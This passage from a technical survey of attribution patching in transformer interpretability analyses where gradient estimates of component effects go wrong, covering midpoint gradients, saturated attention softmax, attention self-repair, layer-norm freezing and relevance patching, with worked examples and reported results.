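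Some indirect evidence suggests that larger changes make the higher-order terms matter more. When Zhang and Wang replaced whole entities, for instance changing "The Eiffel Tower is located in" to "The Colosseum is located in", adding the quadratic term removed 54% of the error in head scores in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M. When they replaced a single token at random, it removed 75% and 72%. The prompts differed in other ways, so the size of the change may not be the only cause. Kramár and colleagues' test with two unrelated snippets of web text suggests that a large change need not ruin the ranking.

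A researcher can't simply choose whichever counterfactual gives the smallest error, because changing the prompt also changes the exact effect.

### Taking the gradient somewhere else

Let m(t) = M(a + tδ) be the metric when the component has moved a fraction t of the way along its gap, with everything before it and alongside it held fixed. The first-order score is m′(0), the slope at the start. The exact effect is the average slope over the whole path:

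Δ = m(1) − m(0) = ∫₀¹ m′(t) dt.

Attribution patching thus uses the slope at one end of the path to approximate the average slope. The slope at the other end, m′(1), is no better in general, but the slope at the midpoint usually is. If the metric is quadratic along the path, m′(t) is linear, so its average equals its value at the midpoint. The midpoint score is then exact, and the scores from the two ends have equal and opposite errors.

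The toy model from the first section, M = 2u + v²/2 − w²/2, is an example of this. Its clean values were v = 2 and w = 0, and its counterfactual values were v = 1 and w = 2.

| Component | Exact effect | Gradient at clean end | Gradient at counterfactual end | Gradient at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | −1.5 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| w | −2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

The midpoint gradient corrects the overestimate for v and recovers w, which the clean-end gradient missed completely. If the metric isn't quadratic, expanding it around the midpoint in both directions cancels all the even-order terms, so the leading error is m‴/24, where m‴ is the third derivative along the path.

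The drawback of the midpoint gradient is that it takes more compute than measuring the exact effect. Each head needs its own run, with that head set halfway to its counterfactual value and everything else clean up to that point. This run requires a forward and a backward pass, whereas measuring the exact effect takes only a forward pass. The far end of the path has the same problem, because its gradient requires a run with only this head fully patched, which is the run activation patching already uses to measure the exact effect. The ordinary counterfactual run doesn't supply this gradient, since everything else in it is counterfactual too. The clean-end gradient takes less compute because all the components share one linearization run.

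A midpoint gradient is worth computing only when many estimates can use it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses one this way to study methods that learn a direction in the residual stream and patch only the part of the state along that direction. One gradient, taken halfway between the original and replacement states, gives a first-order estimate for every possible direction. The second-order error vanishes when the whole state is replaced, but generally not when a single direction is patched, because the midpoint between the full states is not the midpoint of the smaller patch. Other methods move all the components together and average the gradients at several points, which limits the computation but changes the path (see "Does averaging gradients along the way help?").

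### Pairs run in both directions

Tanyel and Ayvaz also derive a relation between the endpoint and midpoint errors for sets that contain every prompt pair twice, the second time with the two prompts exchanged and the sign of the metric reversed. The relation also requires a complete cut, their term for a set of activations through which everything that differs between the prompts must pass. All positions of the residual stream at one layer form a complete cut, and so does the final position after the last layer. Patching a complete cut turns the run into the counterfactual run, so in this case the two original runs are the two ends of one path.

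The ordinary score for the first version of the pair is m′(0). For the exchanged version, both the gap and the metric change sign, so the score is m′(1). Their average is therefore ½(m′(0) + m′(1)), while the midpoint gradient gives m′(½) both times. To leading order, the errors are

- endpoint average: Δ − ½(m′(0) + m′(1)) ≈ −m‴/12
- midpoint: Δ − m′(½) ≈ +m‴/24.

The endpoint error is thus −2 times the midpoint error. This is the classical relation between the trapezoid and midpoint rules for estimating an integral, here that of m′ from 0 to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz name both rules themselves and have checked the relation and its remainder in the proof assistant Lean. The new observation is that averaging attribution scores over exchanged pairs amounts to using the trapezoid rule.

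The exponential example confirms this. With a gap of 0.8, the two ends give scores of 0.800 and 1.780, which average 1.290. The midpoint gives 1.193, and the exact effect is 1.226. The errors, measured as the exact effect minus the estimate, are −0.065 for the endpoint average and +0.032 for the midpoint, a ratio of −2.02. Simpson's rule adds one third of the endpoint average to two thirds of the midpoint score, which cancels the leading errors and gives 1.226, correct to three decimal places.

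Estimating the effect of a complete cut is unnecessary, because the exact effect is the difference in the metric between the two unpatched runs. The relation is more useful for checking how large the third-order term is for a given model and task, since the endpoint average minus the midpoint score is about m‴/8.

Nanda runs each pair with the roles swapped to cancel the model's preference for "John", which also produces a set of this kind. But the second-order errors may not cancel when only a single head or position is patched, because the swapped patch is made among the other prompt's activations, so the two scores belong to different paths. Partial patches can behave quite unlike either original run. In one sentiment task on Pythia-410M, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream at a middle layer, at the positions of one adjective and one verb, and the metric moved 120% as far as it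 did when the whole prompt was switched. Even at a complete cut, the errors cancel only on average, and each prompt keeps its own second-order error.

### Noising and denoising

Noising and denoising produce different errors because they take the gradient at opposite ends. Nanda argues that if an important nonlinearity is nearly flat at the start of the path and steep later, the score will be close to zero and the component will look unimportant. If it is steep at the start and flat at the end, the score will be too large, an error that verification can correct. Reversing the direction can turn the first case into the second, but it also changes the exact effect, because noising and denoising measure different things.

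Kramár and colleagues found a difference between noising and denoising that they could not explain. Their corrected method, AtP*, recomputes attention weights exactly for queries and keys and adds a safeguard against effects that cancel. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-12B, its rankings looked "notably worse" for denoising than for noising, but the noising rankings changed little across three metrics. The evidence is a set of scatter plots of true rank against estimated rank for one model and one task, and the size of the gap is not quantified.

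Nanda had found good agreement for heads on the same task by denoising, so denoising is not always a problem. The difference may come from the counterfactual prompts. Nanda's prompts still repeat one of the two names, so the model performs the same task on both prompts. Kramár and colleagues used prompts with a third name and no repetition, such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Ashley gave a drink to", so denoising takes its gradient in a run where the model has no indirect-object task to solve. The two studies also used different models and components, and nobody has run the comparison that would separate these explanations.

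### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that nonlinearity at the component itself matters little. Their evidence comes from MLP neurons patched before the activation function f. For a neuron with input z, the local curvature is f″(z). In three model families, M″, the second derivative of the whole metric with respect to z, was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the score with ½f″(z)δ² raised the error above 750%, far higher than with no correction.

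This comparison leaves out a factor. Let R be the function that the rest of the network computes from the neuron's output, so that M = R(f(z)). The chain rule gives

M″ = R′·f″ + R″·(f′)².

The first term of M″, R′f″, is the local curvature f″ multiplied by R′, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The second term comes from the curvature of the later network. Because R′ varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, the correlation between M″ and f″ could be low even if all the curvature were local.

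Suppose f(z) = z²/2 and the later network is linear, R(y) = 0.01y. Moving z from 1 to 2 has an exact effect of 0.015 and a first-order score of 0.010. The missing 0.005 comes entirely from the local curvature of f. But the correction ½f″δ² adds 0.5, which is a hundred times too much and raises the score to 0.510, an error of 3,300%. Multiplying the correction by R′ = 0.01 reduces it to 0.005 and makes the score exact.

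A linear path passes on all of the local curvature, scaled by R′, contrary to Zhang and Wang's argument that the later path passes on little of it because it is mostly linear. Their reported range of 2 to 66 for the ratio of M″ to f″ is also hard to reconcile with their error of more than 750%. If M″ were at least twice f″ for every neuron, adding the local term could increase the quadratic error by at most half. The much larger error suggests that f″ is much larger than M″ for many neurons, so the range probably describes averages.

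The previous section provides a better test by comparing neurons patched before and after the activation function. When a neuron is patched after the function, the score is R′·(f(z + δ) − f(z)), which computes the local step exactly. This lowered the median error from about 35% to 4% in one Pythia model and 6% in the other, so more than four fifths of the error for a typical neuron patched before the function comes from the local step.

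The claim is right for head outputs, layer outputs and the residual stream. No activation function lies between these components and the stream, so all the curvature that causes error in their gradient estimates is downstream. Correcting only for a nonlinearity at the component can't reduce that error.

Queries and keys are more like neurons patched before the activation function, since they feed straight into the softmax. In Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the queries and keys with badly underestimated ranks had patches that changed an attention weight a great deal. They recomputed the softmax exactly for each patched query or key and used the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. This removed most of the severe underestimates, although the evidence covers only rankings and doesn't show how much error in magnitude remains. The next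 section explains why saturated attention causes these underestimates.

Zhang and Wang report a median error of 2.9% for a method they label AtP* on heads in Pythia-410M, against 4.4% for the uncorrected score and 1.0% for their own correction. But the method they describe differs from the original AtP*. It linearizes the softmax in the backward pass, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly. It also suppresses gradients from components whose "activation region" changes, whereas the original blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and needs a backward pass for each. Zhang and Wang applied their version to head outputs and neurons, whose scores the original softmax correction leaves unchanged. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about how well the original method works on queries and keys.

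## Why do saturated attention weights hide important queries and keys?

A head's queries and keys affect the output only through its attention weights. The softmax that produces these weights is almost flat near their limits of zero and one. If a head attends almost entirely to one word on the prompt where researchers take the gradient, a small change to a query or key barely moves the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. Patching the query or key may still change it enough to move the head's attention to a different word. A head's values and output don't pass through its own softmax, so this problem mainly affects queries and keys.

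### With one key changing, the softmax is a sigmoid

The softmax takes in a scaled dot product of the query with each key, called an attention logit. Write xⱼ for the attention logit of position j and S for the sum of e^xₖ over all the other positions. The attention weight on position j is then

pⱼ = e^xⱼ / (e^xⱼ + S).

Patching the key at position j changes xⱼ and leaves S alone. Dividing the top and bottom by e^xⱼ gives

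pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−ℓ), with ℓ = xⱼ − ln S.

This is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve. Here ℓ is the log-odds of the weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), so half of the attention goes to position j when ℓ is 0. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), which is largest in the middle, at 0.25, and approaches zero at both ends.

Suppose the log-odds is 6 on the clean prompt, which gives an attention weight of 0.998, and the counterfactual key lowers the log-odds to −2 and the weight to 0.119. The weight falls by 0.878, so the head has moved nearly all its attention elsewhere. But the slope at the clean prompt is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the log-odds change of −8 predicts a fall of 0.02. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 44.

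The opposite error occurs when the path starts in the steep part of the curve. If the log-odds rises from 0 to 8, the weight rises from 0.5 to almost 1. The slope at the start is 0.25, so the linear estimate of the rise is 8 × 0.25 = 2.0, which would put the weight at an impossible 2.5.

| Log-odds | True change in weight | Predicted from the start | Predicted from the end | Predicted from the midpoint |
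|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.840 | −0.840 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 | +0.003 | +0.141 |
| −6 to 6 | +0.995 | +0.030 | +0.030 | +3.000 |

No single linearization point works for all three cases. In the first, only the clean end is saturated, so taking the gradient at the other end works well. In the last, both ends are saturated, so noising and denoising both miss the effect, and the midpoint gradient overestimates it threefold.

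Patching a query changes every attention logit at that position, so the one-variable sigmoid no longer applies. The derivative of pⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) with respect to its own logit and −pⱼpₖ with respect to the logit of another position k. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, all of these derivatives are close to 0, much as in the sigmoid case.

### Recomputing the attention weights

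Kramár and colleagues avoid this error by recomputing the softmax exactly, as the previous section mentioned. Write Gₖ for the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weight on position k, which the ordinary backward pass already supplies. For a patched query, the corrected score is

Σₖ (pₖ after the patch − pₖ before) × Gₖ.

A key can affect the attention of every later position as well as its own, so its formula has another sum. For the key at position t, the corrected score is

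Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ after patching key t − pᵢₖ before) × Gᵢₖ,

where i runs over the positions whose queries can attend to t, and pᵢₖ is the weight that position i puts on position k.

In the first example, suppose G is 3 for the position that loses attention and 1 for all the others. The corrected score is −0.878 × 3 + 0.878 × 1 = −1.76. The ordinary first-order score is −0.04, small enough that an important key could rank among thousands of irrelevant ones. The correction also removes the overestimate in the second example, because recomputed weights can't exceed one. It doesn't fix any error that comes from the layers after the attention weights.

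The query version combines the counterfactual queries with the clean keys, which takes only about as much computation as the attention step of one forward pass. The obvious way to handle the keys is much slower. With T tokens, each head has T keys to patch, and each patch could change T weights for each of T queries, so the work grows with T³.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using the sigmoid. Patching key t changes only one logit for each query, so the weights on the other positions all shrink or grow by the same factor. Once the new weight on t is known, so are all the others, without recomputing them. If the weight on t changes from p to p′, the query's whole contribution to the corrected score is

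(p′ − p)/(1 − p) × (Gₜ − Ḡ),

where Ḡ is the average of G over all positions, weighted by the original attention weights. Ḡ is the same for every key, so the method computes it once per query and then needs only a fixed amount of work for each pair of query and key. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this means about a million steps per head instead of a billion. When p is very close to 1, the formula divides by a tiny number, so the published algorithm works with logarithms to stay accurate. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

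The evidence for the softmax correction comes mainly from the rankings for Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt. Many of the worst misses there involved large changes in attention weight. That alone is weak evidence for saturation, because a query or key can't have a large effect without changing attention. Stronger evidence is that most of the misses disappeared after the correction. Adding their second correction, for effects that cancel along different paths, made less difference on this prompt. When averaging over many prompt pairs, they recommend using only the softmax correction for attention components.

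The correction applies only to patches of the queries and keys themselves. If an earlier head matters because it changes a later head's keys, the estimate of its effect still passes through the later head's saturated softmax. Scoring edges can help, because the same correction applies to edges that end at a query or key.

MLP neurons can saturate too. For an edge that ends at a neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest estimating the change in the neuron's input linearly, applying the activation function exactly, and multiplying the resulting change in output by the gradient at that output. This adds no multiplications if each neuron is a separate component, but it adds many if a whole MLP layer is one component. They don't test this correction, but the much smaller errors for neurons patched after their activation function suggest that it could help a lot.

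### When several positions carry the same information

Attention weights sum to one, so weight removed from one position goes to others. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show that this redistribution can also hide important queries and keys. In their example, a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions' attention logits moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both are removed. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It happens within a single softmax, whereas other kinds of self-repair involve later layers.

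Combining the softmax derivatives with the chain rule gives the gradient for one attention logit:

∂M/∂xⱼ = pⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ pₖ (Gⱼ − Gₖ).

The formula covers both softmax problems. Under saturation, position j has nearly all the attention, so every other pₖ is tiny and the gradient vanishes. If several positions share the attention but affect the metric equally, the differences Gⱼ − Gₖ vanish, and so does the gradient.

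Edin and colleagues derive a bound from the second case. They choose a small threshold ε and assume that G is the same for every position whose weight is above ε. For any such position j, the gradient is at most ε × pⱼ times the sum of |Gⱼ − Gₖ| over the positions k below the threshold. In practice, the values of G are close rather than equal, so the gradient is small but not zero.

A variation on their example shows when a small gradient is a mistake. Two positions with value 1 split 99.75% of the attention equally, and a third with value 0 gets the rest. Treated as one position, the pair has log-odds of 6, as in the first example above.

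| Patch | Exact change in the head's output | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one of the pair's logits by 8 | −0.002 | −0.010 |
| Lower both logits by 8 | −0.878 | −0.020 |

When only one key changes, the small estimate is right because the key's exact effect is tiny. Activation patching on that key also finds almost no effect, as does recomputing the softmax exactly. This is the OR gate case described earlier. Whether the key counts as a false negative depends on whether the researcher wants to measure its individual effect or its contribution to the pair.

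When both logits change, the estimate is wrong by any standard. A single patch can change both if it replaces the query or an earlier component that feeds both keys. Kramár and colleagues' query correction gives the correct new weights when the query is patched, because it recomputes all of them together. Their method has no equivalent correction for patching the earlier component.

To see how common redundancy is, Edin and colleagues searched for important sets of attention weights, those with at least one weight in the top 1% by pⱼGⱼ. They counted such a set as a case of self-repair if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and G varied little across those positions (a standard deviation below 10% of the mean). Every input contained such cases, on average 65 to 1,200 of them depending on the model and dataset. These counts are hard to interpret without a total, since even GPT-2 Small,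 with its 144 heads, computes 43,200 sets of attention weights on a 300-token prompt.

They then took the cases found in Llama-3.2-1B on a fact-checking dataset and removed the two largest attention logits, first separately and then together. Removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. The search had selected cases where the formula predicts this, so the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour depends on it.

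### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' remedy, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate the joint effect. It runs the usual forward passes on the clean and counterfactual prompts, then runs one backward pass with three changed rules. The resulting gradients are multiplied by the activation gaps as usual. GIM doesn't change the model's output, and it takes about as long as ordinary attribution patching.

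During the backward pass, GIM divides the attention logits by a temperature of 2 and uses the resulting, more even weights in the softmax derivative. With only two positions, this halves the log-odds. In the example where the log-odds falls from 6 to −2, the slope at the start rises from 0.0025 to 0.045, so the predicted fall in the weight becomes 0.36 instead of 0.02, compared with a true fall of 0.88. The new rule doesn't correct the opposite error at a log-odds of 0, because halving 0 leaves it unchanged.

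For the redundant pair, the flatter softmax improves the estimate of the two keys' joint effect from −0.02 to −0.26, though the exact value is −0.878. But it worsens the estimate for one key alone, which goes from −0.01 to −0.13, more than 50 times that key's exact effect.

**A frozen normalization.** GIM treats the scaling factor in each layer normalization as a constant, which the next section examines.

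GIM halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. It does this where queries multiply keys, where attention weights multiply values, and inside gated MLP layers. In Edin and colleagues' example, an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Replacing X with 0 lowers the product by 180, but the first-order estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, which halving corrects to 180.

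The halving is exact here only because the replacement is zero. If the replacement is 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved one is 60. In this example, halving improves the estimate only when the replacement is below 1.5, half the original value. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may feed mainly the query or mainly the key, in which case there is little double counting to correct.

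They tested the three rules separately by scoring input tokens, which takes less compute than scoring circuits. Their measure, comprehensiveness, is the average relative drop in the model's output as the highest-scoring tokens are replaced, so higher is better. The figures below are averages of their results over six datasets and five models.

| Rule | Added alone to the ordinary gradient | Removed from GIM |
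|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Flatter softmax | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Frozen normalization | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Halved products | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The flatter softmax, the rule designed for redistribution, contributes the least. On a companion measure, which replaces the lowest-scoring tokens first, the rule helps slightly (0.29 with it and 0.32 without, where lower is better). Most of GIM's advantage therefore comes from the other two rules, at least for tokens. These tests replaced each token with a blank space, and the halving rule may work better with blank spaces than with the matched counterfactual prompts used in most patching experiments.

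### Good circuits, poor scores for single heads

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of circuit-finding tasks, GIM did much better than ordinary edge attribution patching on one of the two main measures, averaging 2.13 against 0.93. This measure is the average share of the model's performance that circuits of different sizes retain. It can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. On the other measure, which ignores the signs of the attribution scores, the two methods were nearly equal (0.07 against 0.08, where lower is better). Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main strength may be telling helpful components from harmful ones.

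Zhang and Wang compared the scores for individual heads with the heads' exact effects and reached the opposite conclusion. GIM's top-5 error was significantly higher than that of ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 34.1% |
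| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 41.4% |

The last row is the exception. Rankings also got worse, so a difference in scale doesn't fully explain the problem. GIM recovered fewer of the top five or top ten heads than ordinary attribution patching in 17 of 18 comparisons. For factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching.

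In a smaller experiment in the same paper, however, GIM lowered the median error across heads from 4.4% to 2.6% on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M. Both results could be right if GIM improves the estimates for typical heads, which matter little, and worsens those for the few that matter most.

The halving rule may explain some of the damage. Suppose a head affects the output only through the queries of one later head. Wang and colleagues found such heads in the indirect-object circuit, where they steer the name movers' attention. Patching one changes the later head's queries but not its keys or values, so the ordinary gradient doesn't count anything twice. GIM still halves the gradient where the attention weights multiply the values and again where the queries multiply the keys, which cuts the score to a quarter before any increase from the flatter softmax. It is unclear how far this explains Zhang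 and Wang's results, because they say they followed the public implementation but describe only its change to the softmax.

Zhang and Wang attribute the disagreement to different aims, because GIM was designed to find edges that make up a faithful circuit, while their test measures the accuracy of scores for single components. A circuit test measures a joint effect, since it removes everything outside the circuit at once. If two redundant edges each have almost no individual effect, a method that ranks edges by individual effects may discard both and lose the behaviour.

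The benchmark has some direct evidence for this. Researchers measured the exact effect of every edge for three of its combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, circuits built from these exact effects scored 2.30 on the first measure, and GIM's circuits scored 2.24. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, circuits built from exact effects scored 1.21 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on multiple-choice questions, while GIM's scored 2.02 and 2.47. Perfect estimates of individual effects would therefore not have produced the best circuits in that model.

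Edin and colleagues say the joint effect is an appropriate target when a patch would change several interacting attention logits, and they call their assumption that this always happens naive. The assumption may be more realistic for early components, which have more chances to affect several logits at once. When they compared methods layer by layer, GIM did best in the early layers, while averaging gradients along a path was slightly better in the middle and late ones. Their own explanation is that models use attention mostly in their early layers, and most of GIM's changes concern attention.

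The choice of target also affects how researchers should verify the scores. Patching one key at a time makes each key in a redundant pair look like a false positive, even when GIM's high scores for both are correct. To check such a pair, researchers need to patch both keys in the same run.

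## What goes wrong at layer normalization, and does freezing it help?

Almost every patch passes through several layer normalizations on its way to the output. Each one subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned constants. Only the division is nonlinear, so a gradient handles the other steps exactly. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama models, skips the subtraction but has the same kind of division.

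Once the mean is zero, the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length, or norm. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every vector the same length, so only the direction of the stream affects the next layer, and doubling every entry has no effect.

### What the gradient leaves out

Nanda explains the problem by splitting a change in the residual stream into two parts. The part parallel to the residual stream vector changes only its length, which normalization undoes, so the derivative in that direction is zero. A tiny perpendicular change doesn't affect the length, so the derivative in that direction is the same as if the model divided by a constant.

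This is correct for tiny changes. But suppose the replacement has the same length as the original and points in a different direction. To reach it, the stream has to move backwards along its old direction as well as sideways. The gradient leaves out the backward part, so it estimates the effect of adding the new content without removing the old.

For example, suppose the stream has two entries. The first, s, is the same on both prompts, and the second changes from 1 to −1. The metric is the second entry divided by the norm. The norm is √(s² + 1) on both prompts, so the exact effect is −2/√(s² + 1). The first-order score is the exact effect multiplied by s²/(s² + 1), the fraction of the squared norm that comes from the first entry.

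| Shared entry s | Exact effect | First-order score | Score as a share of the exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.199 | −0.197 | 99% |
| 3 | −0.632 | −0.569 | 90% |
| 1 | −1.414 | −0.707 | 50% |
| 0 | −2.000 | 0 | 0% |

Normalization does little harm to the estimate if most of the stream stays the same. Nanda expects this to usually hold for small patches, since two unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Normalization should do more harm when the whole stream is patched. Nanda had expected the estimates for those patches to be almost perfect near the last layer, where the logits are close to a linear function of the stream, and was surprised by how bad they were.

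### Holding the denominator fixed

Nanda suggests treating the denominator as a constant in the backward pass, which changes the gradients but not the model's output. In the example above, the frozen score equals the exact effect in all four rows because the norm never changes. Nanda considers freezing principled if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything, and "pretty broken" if it does.

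Kramár and colleagues work out when freezing should help, using a model that does nothing except normalize: M(n) = n/|n|. Its output is a vector, so they measure error as the distance between the predicted and true outputs. They put the clean activation at (1, 0) and the replacement at (x, y). The true output is the replacement scaled to length 1. The ordinary gradient predicts (1, y), since it ignores any movement along the clean direction, and the frozen version predicts (x, y), since it divides by the clean norm of 1. The errors are

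- ordinary gradient: √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/√(x² + y²))
- frozen denominator: |√(x² + y²) − 1|.

| Replacement | Ordinary error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.012 | 0.094 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| (1.2, 2.4) | 1.60 | 1.68 |

In the first row, the replacement has the same norm as the clean activation and is at right angles to it, which is the case Nanda worried about. The next two rows show the drawback of freezing. Because the frozen backward pass doesn't compute the true derivative, making the change ten times smaller reduces the error only about tenfold, compared with about a hundredfold for the ordinary backward pass.

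Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing always helps when the cosine similarity between the two activations is below 1/2 (an angle of more than 60 degrees), unless x is above 1, meaning the replacement reaches further along the clean direction than the clean activation does. The last row is one of those exceptions. At higher similarities, freezing often hurts.

The rule is easier to see in terms of the cosine c and the ratio r of the replacement's norm to the clean norm. The squared errors become (1 − c)² + (1 − c²)(r − 1)² for the ordinary gradient and (r − 1)² for the frozen version, so freezing wins exactly when

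|r − 1| < (1 − c)/|c|.

At a cosine of 0.9, freezing therefore helps only if the norms agree to within 11%, and at 0.99 only if they agree to within 1%. By the same formula, freezing also gives the larger error when the replacement points the opposite way and is more than three times as long, an exception that the published rule omits. At (−3.5, 0), for example, the error is 2.5 with freezing and 2 without it. This is unlikely to happen in residual streams.

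On this basis, Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to help with whole residual streams but not with small components, including almost all those in their study. They did not test either prediction on a real model.

### What happened in real models

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether normalization is the main source of error by removing it. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization of GPT-2 Small with a fixed number, one normalization at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. The final model's loss was only 0.07 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned for equally long with its normalization intact.

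They then denoised the residual stream before each layer on 480 indirect-object prompts and compared the scores with the exact effects. The scores were no better without normalization, though they should have been much better. The average improvement per layer over the fine-tuned copy was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

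This is good evidence that normalization isn't the only obstacle, but it isn't quite a test of freezing. A frozen backward pass is meant to predict the effects of ablation in a model that still normalizes, while here fine-tuning changed the model, and removing normalization changed the exact effects as well as the scores.

Another of their experiments tests freezing on small components. Direct logit attribution estimates a head's direct effect on the logits by holding the final normalization denominator at its original value. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the exact direct effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream, across 1,000 text sequences. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. In the model without normalization, the error was necessarily zero.

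An error this large is possible even for components that barely change the stream, because the metric was the correct token's logit and the denominator rescales all of it. Suppose that logit is 15, of which one head contributes 0.1, and that removing the head shortens the stream by 1%. The rest of the logit grows by about 0.15, so the logit rises by 0.05, whereas the frozen estimate is a fall of 0.1. If the metric were a logit difference of 3.5, the same rescaling would add only 0.035. The 49% may therefore exaggerate the problem for the metrics that most patching studies use. Baroni and colleagues also didn't measure how well the ordinary gradient does on these heads, so freezing could still be the better of two poor options.

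The evidence from GIM, the method from the previous section that includes a frozen denominator, is also mixed. Removing the freeze made its token scores worse on average, but the effect varied by model. In Llama-3.2-1B, comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets, from 0.69 to 0.36 on one. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it rose on five and stayed level on the sixth, although the companion measure got worse on five. These tests blank out whole input tokens, which is a larger change than most patches.

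Edin and colleagues also freeze the denominator to keep one cause of self-repair out of the score. Removing a component shortens the residual stream, so normalization enlarges what everything else contributes. Activation patching includes this compensation, so a score that excludes it estimates a different quantity. Excluding it from the measurement too requires freezing the denominators during the real ablations. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in GPT-2 Small as a control and finds that rescaling isn't the source of the signal its method uses to detect backup heads.

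### Relevance patching

The strongest results for freezing come from relevance patching (RelP), which combines it with other changes. RelP is the modified backward pass from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that did much better than attribution patching on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. It multiplies the activation gap by a "propagation coefficient" instead of the gradient. The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that starts with the model's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, using a fixed rule for each type of operation. In practice, most of the rules amount to treating part of an operation as constant during an otherwise ordinary backward pass.

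| Operation | Treated as constant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | the denominator | gradient of a division by a constant |
| Activation function f(x), such as GELU or SiLU | the factor f(x)/x | slope f(x)/x replaces f′(x) |
| Product of two activations, as in gated MLPs | half of the product | gradient is halved |
| Attention | the attention weights | no gradient reaches queries or keys |
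| Linear map | nothing | ordinary gradient |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but don't use it in their experiments. They apply the product rule only to Qwen2 and Gemma-2, because the GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated MLPs. For linear maps, they use the ordinary gradient, the simplest of several available rules.

The rules aim for conservation, meaning that the scores at each layer should add up to the quantity being explained. With zero as the replacement, the ordinary gradient scores each input by multiplying it by its gradient. If scaling an operation's inputs by t scales its output by tᵏ, Euler's theorem implies that these scores add up to k times the output, so they are conserved when k is 1, as it is for a linear map. For normalization, k is 0, so the scores of the contributions to the stream sum to zero, however much the contributions matter together. For a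 product of two linear functions of the input, k is 2, which is the double counting that GIM also corrects. Freezing the normalization's denominator and halving the product's scores both restore conservation.

Conservation constrains only the sum of the component scores, so individual scores can still be wrong. It also applies to zero ablation, whereas patching usually replaces an activation with one from another prompt.

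The activation rule has similar limits. When a GELU neuron's input falls from 2 to 0, its output falls by 1.95. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 2.17, and the rule correctly predicts 1.95. But when the input rises from −3 to 2, the output rises by 1.96, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.06 and the rule predicts a rise of only 0.01. So even with the rule, a neuron looks unimportant if it is off on the prompt where researchers take the gradient.

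Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured how well attribution patching and RelP correlate with activation patching on the indirect-object task. Each pair below gives the correlation for attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
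| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

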